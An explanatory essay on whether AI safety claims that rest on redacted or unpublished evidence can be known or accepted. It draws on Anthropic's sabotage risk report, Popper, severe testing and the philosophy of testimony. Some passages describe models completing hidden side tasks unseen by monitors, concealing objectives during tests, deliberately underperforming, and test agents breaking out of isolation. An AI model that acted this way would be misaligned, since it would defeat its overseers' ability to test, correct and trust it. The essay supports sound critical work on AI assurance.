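# Safety claims that rest on unpublished evidence: whether they can be known, and when to accept them

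## What does it mean for a safety claim to rest on unpublished evidence?

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk of harm, in a stated use, is below an acceptable level. Drug companies make such claims about medicines, operators make them about nuclear plants, and software developers now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). The people who make a safety claim usually have more evidence than they publish, so outsiders can inspect only part of the support for it. This raises the questions of whether an outsider can know that the claim is true and whether a regulator or a buyer should act on it.

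Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* is a typical case. Anthropic, an AI developer, published it in February 2026 to assess Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The report considers the risk that the model, working inside an organisation that relies on it, might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It removed some passages from the public version because they might help people misuse the model or would reveal commercially sensitive information. One redaction falls under Anthropic's supporting claim that Opus 4.6 still makes too many slips, such as deleting files by accident, to keep a secret goal hidden across many tests. A footnote there marks content withheld to protect intellectual property. A reader of the public version cannot tell whether the missing text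 is another example, a statistic or a qualification.

### The three layers of a safety claim

Anyone who takes the rating on trust has to believe three separate things: that Anthropic ran certain tests and got certain results, that those results are evidence that the model is safe, and that the model is safe enough.

An evaluation called SHADE-Arena illustrates the gap between a test result and the conclusions drawn from it. The testers instruct the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on an ordinary one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read that reasoning, and 16% of the time when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic interprets this result to mean that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. It concedes that this interpretation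 is open to doubt because it had no human scores for comparison and no clear threshold for concern, and did not train the model specifically to bring out the ability. Its overall verdict combines this interpretation with evidence about training, monitoring and security, across eight routes by which sabotage might lead to disaster.

A result can be accurate and still not support a safety claim. In another evaluation, of misbehaviour so rare that testing would miss it, Anthropic concluded that it had failed to draw out what the model could do, and it placed no confidence in the scores. A verdict can also turn out to be wrong even when the published results are correct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document issued in February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk, including the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million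 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company revised its assessment of what this risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, who used the company's feedback platforms. The February analysis had left those platforms out, and readers could not have found the omission by rechecking the published test scores.

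A developer can publish some of the evidence for a safety claim and withhold the rest. To support a claim that its training did not reward power-seeking, Anthropic had an earlier model score every training environment for that tendency. It published the scoring instructions and the highest score, 18 out of 100, but not the environments. An outsider can therefore judge whether the instructions are sensible but cannot rerun the scoring.

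### Safety cases

Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objective (the claim itself), the arguments for it, the evidence supporting those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The paper's example of an objective is that the yearly probability of an AI system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. A system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. The public has no fixed role in this process, so a safety case can serve its traditional purpose without being published.

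Safety cases come from hazardous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether such rules made developers examine the safety of the whole system. Defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles adopted safety cases later. The move to advanced AI dates from 2024, when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) proposed that developers argue that the probability of catastrophe during a period of use is below a set threshold, such as 0.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into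 their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases have lost much of the original practice, in which work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In much of the AI literature, the case is instead made at release, on the grounds that testers found nothing dangerous. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. The difference also matters for secrecy, because the record of design decisions sits in the developer's files, while an outsider with access to a released model can repeat at least some of the tests.

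An older complaint is that safety cases give false assurance. Clymer and colleagues discuss the engineer Nancy Leveson's point that a safety argument may leave out an important danger and its reviewers may not notice. They recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", an idea Charles Haddon-Cave proposed after investigating the loss of a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The problem Leveson describes is likely to get worse as the evidence becomes less public, because fewer people can spot what is missing.

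Anthropic's risk reports have the main parts of a safety case: a claim about the level of risk, arguments for that claim, and evidence supporting the arguments. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Who can see the evidence

Unpublished evidence here means evidence that the claimant cites or relies on and that the public cannot inspect, whether or not a reviewer has seen it. Access to it varies in degree. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, was the outside reviewer in the Opus 4.6 case. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety.

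| Who can see the evidence | Example | What everyone else has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The SHADE-Arena scores that Anthropic published | The evidence itself |
| A regulator | The full file behind a nuclear plant's safety case | The regulator's decision |
| A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement | The five passages that METR read | The reviewer's published verdict |
| The claimant alone | Raw records of internal tests | The claimant's summary |
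| Nobody outside even knows that it exists | An incident that the claimant has not disclosed | Nothing |

Blacked-out passages are the most visible kind of unpublished evidence, but they may be a small part of it. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions, along with information in private correspondence that Anthropic's public text doesn't mention. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said that it had given METR additional documentation on how it ruled out a dangerous level of autonomy, and that it was leaving this documentation out of the report. The contents page of the broader February report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can see that Anthropic withheld something but not what it was about.

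Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a promise to disclose the existence of every redaction. That promise covers deletions from a finished text, but not material that the drafters never included, sometimes because they did not know about it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems on the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained another incident, from January 2026,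 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet found that incident when it rated the model's sabotage risk in February, so publishing everything it had considered for the rating would not have revealed the incident.

### Reasons for withholding, and who can assess them

Anthropic's policy lists four main reasons for redaction: legal obligations (including national security restrictions), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Companies and governments in other fields give much the same reasons, and patient privacy is prominent in medicine. Outsiders can assess some of these reasons far better than others.

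Patient privacy is probably the easiest reason for withholding evidence for outsiders to assess. People outside a drug company know roughly what a clinical record contains, and the law on such records is public. A critic who hasn't seen any of the records can still ask whether removing names and dates would solve the problem.

Misuse risk is harder to assess. A specialist can often tell whether a topic is hazardous and how much the open literature already covers, and the text around a deletion may show whether hazardous detail would belong there. But only someone who has read the missing sentences can judge whether they would help an attacker.

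Outsiders can also only partly check national security and other legal grounds for withholding evidence. They can look up an export-control rule but cannot confirm that a given passage falls under it. Anthropic's legal category also includes contracts with third parties, which a company enters by choice.

Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason for outsiders to assess, and the one in which the claimant has the most obvious stake. Anthropic says it removes commercially sensitive information when publishing it would not bring a commensurate public benefit. To check that judgment, a reader would need to know how much the removed passage would help a competitor and how much it would add to the public's understanding, and both depend on what the passage says. The label on a removed passage can also be slightly misleading. METR read the passages and found that one of those marked as intellectual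 property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

Even when a developer is right to withhold evidence, such as a passage that would help someone build a weapon, the public still lacks whatever support that evidence gave. Anthropic recognises this problem in its definition of a "significantly redacted" report: one that omits so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. For its most capable models, such a report triggers a mandatory outside review. The company's own officers, its board or its oversight trust decide whether a report meets the definition, although at least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can raise concerns.

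### Knowing, believing and accepting

Suppose that a hospital manager read the February ratings in March 2026 and believed them. She had some justification, since the document was detailed and listed weaknesses in its own case. But if Anthropic's August correction is right, the risk in February was higher than she thought, so she did not know that it was very low, even though her belief was reasonable. Knowledge requires a true claim and grounds that connect the believer to the truth by more than luck. Someone who believed a correct rating merely because the report looked professional would not have known that it was correct either.

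Accepting a claim means deciding to act as if it were true, which is different from believing it. The manager might doubt the rating and still accept it for scheduling appointments, where mistakes do little harm and she can switch the system off. A regulator might believe a claim but refuse to accept it for a licence until someone independent has examined the evidence. Whether to accept a claim properly depends on the stakes, the alternatives and how easily the decision can be reversed. These factors have much less to do with whether the claim is true. A person who asks whether to "trust" a safety claim may be asking about any of the three, and the answers can differ.

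### Claims that nobody can check

A claim is verifiable by a particular party if that party could check it with the access and means it has. For example, Anthropic's technical staff and METR can read the passages missing from the Opus 4.6 report, but members of the public can't, only because they don't have permission.

Other parts of the same report cannot be directly verified by anyone, including Anthropic. The company writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle, by studying the model in isolation, whether it is deceiving its testers, so it relies on several kinds of indirect evidence. Publishing every redacted line would not change this. Very small probabilities are also hard to verify. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective of a yearly chance below one in ten million. By a standard statistical rule, the number of event-free years needed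 for 95% confidence is about three divided by the yearly probability, or about 30 million years in this case. Observation cannot confirm such a figure, so confidence in it has to come from argument about how the system works. Anthropic (2025) gave no figure in its pilot report, saying that it understood the routes to harm too poorly to agree on a precise probability.

More disclosure can therefore fix the first kind of uncheckability, while the second requires better science or a more modest claim. Both differ from unfalsifiability in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, regardless of who is allowed to make that observation.

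## Is a claim that outsiders cannot check unfalsifiable?

A safety claim is usually still falsifiable when the evidence for it is secret, though critics often say otherwise. Suppose a drug company announces that its new painkiller does not raise the risk of heart attacks, but keeps the trial data to itself. Many possible observations would contradict the claim, such as an excess of heart attacks among people who take the drug. Researchers who have never seen the trial data could find that excess in hospital records, but they couldn't check the company's reasons for making the claim. During a long dispute over what makes a statement meaningful or scientific, philosophers of science worked out the tools for distinguishing claims that can't be falsified from claims whose supporting evidence can't be checked.

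### The verification principle

In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, held that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could verify it. Ayer (1952) gave the best-known English version in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936. He held that a sentence is factually significant to a person if, and only if, that person knows what observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, used the principle to criticize metaphysics, including Martin Heidegger's sentence "Nothingness nothings", which is grammatical but can't be supported or undermined by any observation.

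A claim with secret evidence easily passes Ayer's test, which requires only that a person know which observations would settle the matter, even if nobody can make them yet. His example was the existence of mountains on the far side of the moon, which no one had seen when he wrote. Someone without access to a company's test records is in much the same position, except that they lack permission rather than technology.

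The principle failed anyway, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives three of the objections to it. Under the principle, universal statements such as "all swans are white" would be meaningless, because no number of observed swans could verify them, yet scientific laws have this form. "Unicorns exist" would count as scientific, although no search could show it to be false. The principle would also be meaningless by its own standard, since no observation could verify it.

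Ayer loosened his version in response. A sentence now had meaning if, combined with other premises, it implied some observation that those premises did not imply by themselves. Critics showed that any sentence meets this criterion. For example, the nonsense sentence "the number seven is jealous" can be combined with the premise "if the number seven is jealous, this page is white". Together they imply that the page is white, which the premise alone does not, so the nonsense sentence counts as meaningful. Carnap replaced verification with degrees of confirmation, but in his systems a universal law's degree of confirmation was zero, however many observations agreed with it.

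### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher outside the Circle, instead wanted a criterion to tell empirical science apart from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* (Popper, 1959), the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, proposes that a system counts as empirical science only if experience can refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this condition, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not.

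Popper wrote that falsifiability "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it", and he complained that readers kept mistaking it for a new theory of meaning. He didn't offer it as a definition of knowledge either, since he thought that no amount of testing could establish a theory as true or even as probable. "The moon is made of cheese", for example, is falsifiable but false. Calling a safety claim falsifiable therefore gives nobody a reason to believe it.

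*Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) gives the exact definition. A theory is falsifiable if it conflicts with at least one "basic statement", which is a report that some particular thing happened at a particular place and time. Basic statements include every conceivable report of this kind, true or false, and Popper calls the ones that conflict with a theory its potential falsifiers. Falsifiability is a relation between statements, so withholding or redacting evidence doesn't change it. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 18% of the hidden side tasks in one evaluation. A log showing 40% would have contradicted that claim, whether or not the public could read the log.

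Secret evidence does fall short of another of Popper's demands, his proposed rule of method that only statements which different people can test may enter science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the rule covers even the observation reports scientists use to test their theories. Testing has to stop somewhere, and it stops at reports that the research community agrees to accept. Popper compared this agreement to a jury's verdict, which follows public rules and which a later court can overturn. In a passage reproduced in the blog idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he traced objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to any one scientist's effort to be unbiased.

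When a developer keeps its records private, only its own staff and any outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can check the claims that rest on them. Those reviewers are rarely rivals who could gain a reputation by finding a mistake. People working in secret can still criticize one another's work. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project checked one another's calculations, and they included some of the best critics in the field. But secrecy lets the claimant influence who the critics are. Whether everyone else may believe the result on the claimant's word is a question about testimony, which falsifiability doesn't answer.

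### What one event can settle

Popper's criterion rests on a logical asymmetry. A report of a single case can contradict a universal statement, but no collection of such reports can prove one. Statements that something exists work the other way round.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "This system will never do X" | Nothing, while the system can still run | One case of X |
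| "This system is able to do X" | One case of X | Nothing conclusive, since a better attempt might succeed |
| "The chance of X is below one in a million per use" | Nothing conclusive, though many uses without X support it | Nothing conclusive, though too many cases of X count against it |

A claim that a system is unable to do something is a universal statement, because it means that no way of asking will ever get the system to do it. Claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability have this form. Testers can show that a model is able to write a working computer virus by getting it to write one, but if they fail, the reason may be that they asked badly.

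Leaving evidence unpublished therefore weakens reassuring claims more than alarming ones. A single example is enough to show that a dangerous ability exists, and another laboratory can repeat it. To judge a claim that the ability is absent, an outsider needs to know how the testers searched, for how long, with what tools, and what near misses they had. That is much more material, and much of it is the kind that companies keep private.

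A report of a counterexample isn't enough to refute even a claim that something never happens. Popper distinguished falsifiability from falsification and held that scientists should treat a theory as refuted only when they find an effect that others can reproduce. This rule suits a law of physics better than a safety claim, since one crash refutes the claim that an aircraft never crashes, even if nobody can reproduce it. But the reason for the rule still applies, because someone has to establish that the event happened. If a customer reports that an AI agent deleted her files without permission, and only the developer has detailed logs, she may be unable to show that the agent, and not a colleague, deleted them.

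### How many trials a very low risk requires

Most serious safety claims are that a risk is low, not that it is zero. Strictly speaking, no observation contradicts a claim about probability. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per use could fail ten times in a row, although this would be extremely unlikely. Popper treated this as a problem of method. Investigators need to decide, before they look, which improbable results they will count as a refutation.

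The rule of dividing three by the probability comes from the simplest case, in which nothing goes wrong. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

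(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the risk were higher than this, the probability of at least one failure would have been above 95%.

If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 1%. If the same happens with 3,000 patients, it could still be as high as 0.1%. It takes about three million trials without a failure to show in this way that a risk is below one in a million.

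A rule for rejecting the claim must also specify a number of failures. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million will fail three times, on average, in three million trials. If investigators reject the claim after seven or more failures, they will wrongly reject it for such a system about 3% of the time. They will correctly reject it for a system that is three times as dangerous in roughly four cases out of five. If there are one to six failures, the test neither refutes the claim nor establishes it. Even a single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million, which is over the limit.

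These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million slight rewordings of one question are not a million independent trials, and the bound does not cover kinds of input that the testers left out. Three million trials may be practical for short questions to a chatbot, but they usually aren't for tasks that take an agent hours or for harms counted per year.

To calculate the bound, an outsider needs the number of trials, the number of failures and a description of how the testers chose the trials. A developer could usually publish all of this without revealing any dangerous questions. Readers would still have to trust the count, but they could see how strong a claim it would support if it were accurate. Anthropic's rating of "very low" has no number attached, so no count of failures would contradict it.

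### How assumptions protect a claim

Nobody tests a claim by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experimenter who derives a prediction from a theory also relies on assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, either the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Willard Van Orman Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

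Adding an assumption to save a theory is sometimes the right thing to do. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where it must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper approved because the added assumption led to a new prediction that could have failed. He objected to assumptions that only save the theory. He also listed other ways to escape refutation, such as quietly changing a definition or questioning the observer's competence.

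Imre Lakatos, a colleague and critic of Popper's, suggested in 1970 judging a series of such adjustments over time. Scientists protect a core of central ideas and adjust the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only accounted for facts that others had already found.

Secrecy makes the two kinds of adjustment hard to tell apart. If an AI system causes harm, its developer may reply that a badly configured filter was to blame and that the model itself is as safe as before. This could be a genuine explanation, as Neptune was for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, or an excuse. Outsiders could tell which from the configuration records, but if the developer withholds them, the two look the same. Popper's test still helps a little, because a genuine explanation usually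 implies something new that outsiders can watch for, such as an end to similar incidents once the developer has repaired the filter. Anthropic's August revision differed from both kinds of adjustment, because the company gave up its February rating of the weapons risk instead of trying to rescue it.

AI evaluations depend on a particularly long list of assumptions. In the usual procedure, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes it, testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design practice tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to perform them. To conclude from a poor performance that the model is safe, they have to assume that they thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the practice task would fail the real one, and that they got the model to show everything it can do. Forecasts about future models need more assumptions,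 including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for harm a model might cause by acting on its own. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend the list, with review by outside experts, and to stop development where the defence is inadequate. Few regulators would take a step as drastic as halting development, but the publishing requirement is useful without it. A developer can often disclose an assumption when it can't disclose the results that depend on it, although Barnett and Thiergart would exempt from publication any list that would alert attackers to new methods.

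Once an assumption is public, outsiders can recognise when it fails. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The break-in publicly refuted the assumption that the test kept the agents isolated. The victim of such a failure can observe it without seeing the developer's files, although tracing it to its source may require the developer's help.

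### From falsifiability to severe testing

Many philosophers now doubt that falsifiability separates science from non-science. Larry Laudan, in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), observed that flat-earthers and creationists make plenty of claims that can be tested and have been refuted. If being falsifiable were enough, those claims would be scientific. In 1982 a federal judge in Arkansas had struck down a law that required schools to give creationism equal treatment, partly on the grounds that creationism is not falsifiable. Laudan thought the judge should have said that the evidence had shown creationism to be false. He advised people to stop asking whether a claim is scientific and to ask how well the evidence supports it.

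Others have tried to defend the distinction. Massimo Pigliucci replied in 2013 that Laudan demanded a strict definition, which few useful concepts have, and that a cluster of features can still separate astronomy from astrology. Sven Ove Hansson called a claim pseudoscientific if it is too unreliable to trust but its leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge available. For safety claims, Laudan's advice seems right whoever wins this argument, because a regulator deciding on a licence needs to know how hard anyone has tried to show that an assurance is wrong, whether or not it counts as scientific.

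Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, built a theory of evidence around that question in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A severe test is one that a claim would probably have failed if it were false. Mayo counts passing such a test as good evidence for the claim, but passing a test is no evidence if the claim would have passed even if it were false. Popper also asked for severe tests, but he denied that surviving them gives any positive reason to think a theory true. Mayo allows people to rely on a claim to the extent that tests have probed it. Bayesian critics, including Colin Howson, object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was before the test.

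A result can be a severe test of a modest claim but barely test a more ambitious one. A thousand independent trials with no failures are strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would almost certainly have produced at least one failure. But a rate of one in ten thousand would produce no failures about 90% of the time, so the same result is very weak evidence that the rate is as low as one in a million.

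Severity also depends on a test's history, which a published score doesn't show. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and a company runs a set of 100 trials on it. The chance of seeing no failures is about 37%. If the company runs five such sets, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to about 90%. If the company publishes only that set, it has reported a true result, but from a test the system was very likely to pass. The same problem arises if developers adjust a model until it passes and then report the pass. An outsider judging severity may find a record of every test the company planned and ran more useful than detailed results from the tests it chose to publish.

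### Claims that no result would change

A claim can be falsifiable in principle but worded so that no test will ever count against it. Vague terms are one cause, and outside reviewers of safety evidence have complained about them. The claimant can decide afterwards what "robust", "appropriate safeguards" or "very low" meant. An open-ended scope has the same effect. If a company says its product is safe "in its intended use" but doesn't define that use, it can call any harmful use unintended.

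A claim is also untestable in practice if nobody has said which result would change the conclusion. Popper insisted that investigators agree on this beforehand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and his favourite example of a theory that failed this test was psychoanalysis. In one case he described, a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man risks his life to save the child. Popper complained that Freud's theory can explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation, so it doesn't predict what either man will do. A developer does something similar if it treats reassuring test results as proof that the model is safe and alarming ones as proof that its testing works. Anthropic had no clear threshold for concern when Opus 4.6 scored 18%, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 30% or 60% would have changed the verdict.

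A developer could instead state what would make it withdraw a claim, as in this example: "In the year after release, with the filter running on all traffic, fewer than one in 10,000 requests from a fixed list will get a usable answer, as judged by a named laboratory. If the laboratory finds more, we will withdraw the claim." The list of requests could stay secret. Stating such conditions reveals very little sensitive evidence, so public safety and trade secrecy are poor excuses for leaving them out. The disadvantage for the developer is that people can show when it is wrong.

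A precise claim may still be impossible to test directly. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten-million objective, which a developer could test only by breaking it into parts, such as how often a filter fails or how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

### Hidden dispositions

Some claims are hard to test even when they are worded precisely and the records are open. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this is true of claims about what an AI model is disposed to do when nobody is testing it. They object to using behavioural tests, in which evaluators observe only a model's outputs, to show that a model has no hidden objectives. They point out that a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. In Mayo's terms, the claim "this model has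 no hidden objective" would pass such a test even if it were false.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion. Publication can help only with the first fault. If a company released every transcript of its behavioural tests, its claim about hidden objectives would still be fragile, because those tests are the wrong kind of evidence for it. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for other purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a certain ability.

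The argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly. But a model needs skill to hide its objective, because it has to recognise every test and never slip. Behavioural tests can therefore provide indirect evidence about hidden objectives by showing that a model lacks this skill, as Anthropic argued of Opus 4.6. Evaluators may underestimate the skill, though, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test, as Barnett and Thiergart warn. The indirect argument also gets weaker as models become more capable. So "cannot verify" is correct only if it means "cannot prove", because the tests can still provide some support.

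Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One tool for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether, for example, a response is deceptive. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a contest in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did better at uncovering a planted objective than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the contest doesn't show how much the tools alone helped. In both cases the researchers had access that outside evaluators seldom get.

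Internal evidence can be unreliable too. A probe may detect something that only accompanies deception in its training examples, and a developer could train a model to look honest to the probe. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by asking for three kinds of internal evidence that must agree. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance, and the verdict would be published even if the check failed. They concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter.

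Seth and Sankarapu's claim about what governments demand is weaker than their claim about evidence. They classified 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks but checked only four against the primary legal text. California's law on advanced AI, for instance, requires developers to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that developers must also be able to show the absence of hidden objectives, on the grounds that such a report would not be meaningful otherwise.

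A developer may also not need to show that a model has good dispositions if it can show that monitoring and restricted access would prevent serious harm even from a model with bad ones. This claim is about the whole system in a stated use, and evaluators can test much of it by attacking the safeguards. It has its own assumptions, including isolation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that evidence about safeguards bears on a different question from evidence about the model. That is true, but a safety claim is about the risk of harm, and for many uses what matters is whether the safeguards would prevent that harm.

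To their credit, Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by behavioural tests alone. But it would be hard to know how many the evaluators had missed. Researchers can measure that only by deliberately planting objectives in models and counting how often testers find them, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

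## Can one know that a system is safe on its maker's word?

Most people know their own date of birth only because someone told them. Even a birth certificate is a clerk's record of what somebody else reported. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, and the word covers any statement offered to others as true, including a company's statement that its product is safe. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, writes that most philosophers agree that people can learn from what others tell them, but debate how and when. Experts depend on testimony too. The National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) points out that scientists are mostly in the position of laypeople in sciences other than their own.

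An outsider who hasn't seen a company's test records may still know that its product is safe. For example, someone can know that her new kettle won't electrocute her without ever having read an electrical test report. It is less obvious that a hospital can know in the same way that an AI model won't tamper with the hospital's records.

### Two accounts of testimony

David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, held that people should believe what others tell them only so far as experience gives them reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view reductionism, because it reduces learning from others to perception, memory and inference. In one version, the hearer needs evidence that people in general tell the truth. C.A.J. Coady objected that nobody could collect this evidence without relying on more testimony, and that nobody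 has time to check enough reports about history or medicine personally. Elizabeth Fricker's version requires only evidence that the speaker is reliable on this subject and occasion. Critics reply that even this is too much to ask of a three-year-old listening to her parents or a traveller asking a stranger the way to a hotel.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they may rely on this disposition until they have reason not to. Coady and Tyler Burge defend modern versions of this view. Burge holds that people may accept whatever someone intelligibly presents to them as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Critics usually object that this licenses gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their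 friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the story, but believing it would be odd.

For safety claims, Fricker's and Burge's accounts lead to much the same advice. Fricker requires a hearer to have a positive reason to trust the maker from the start. On Burge's account, the hearer needs no such reason until she has grounds for doubt, but most buyers have those grounds because they know the maker profits if people believe the claim. They then need some reason to set the doubt aside, such as knowing that courts punish false claims, and this is the kind of reason Fricker requires. The kettle buyer has such reasons even if she never thinks about them, since she knows that kettles are common and that dangerous ones get recalled.

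Some philosophers combine the two accounts. On one hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust sensible, but the speaker must actually be reliable. This view seems to fit safety claims best. It explains how two buyers can have equally good reasons for trust, yet only one gains knowledge, because the other relied on a careless company.

### Knowledge without the evidence

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that someone else has the evidence for it. His main example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and about 50 more collecting data. Five groups then divided up the analysis, and one spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. The work isolated 47 events. Many team members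 could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the research team as a whole knows it. Under either option, a rule that nobody may claim to know something without inspecting the evidence would rule out most of the knowledge claims in modern science. He added that someone who tried to do without experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

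His argument defeats the simplest complaint against unpublished evidence, that outsiders can't know what they haven't checked. But the physicists were in a different position from a company's customers. A physicist who doubted a co-author's number could ask to see the measurements. One of them also expected another group to get a better measurement within about three years. Hardwig thought bias among scientific colleagues doesn't matter so much because "they will be found out". People can be found out only if someone with a reason to look can get the evidence or produce their own.

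Hardwig observes that scientists don't repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems wrong. So publication probably protects against fraud and carelessness mostly through the threat of checking, which makes both risky. If so, a court or inspector with the power to open a company's files could also make the company careful without publication, provided the company believed they might use that power.

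Secrecy also puts outside experts in the position of laypeople, because they cannot examine the evidence. Hardwig advises laypeople to defer to experts because laypeople lack the training to judge the evidence, or even whether their own objections are any good. A toxicologist at a rival laboratory has that training and lacks only permission to see the company's data. Her objection to the company's safety claim may be excellent, and Hardwig's argument gives her no reason to drop it just because the company's staff have seen more data.

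### Choosing whom to believe

In a later article (1991), Hardwig called trust in experts "at least partially blind". Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think they are good. He considered a novice facing two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Secrecy affects some of these kinds of evidence much more than others.

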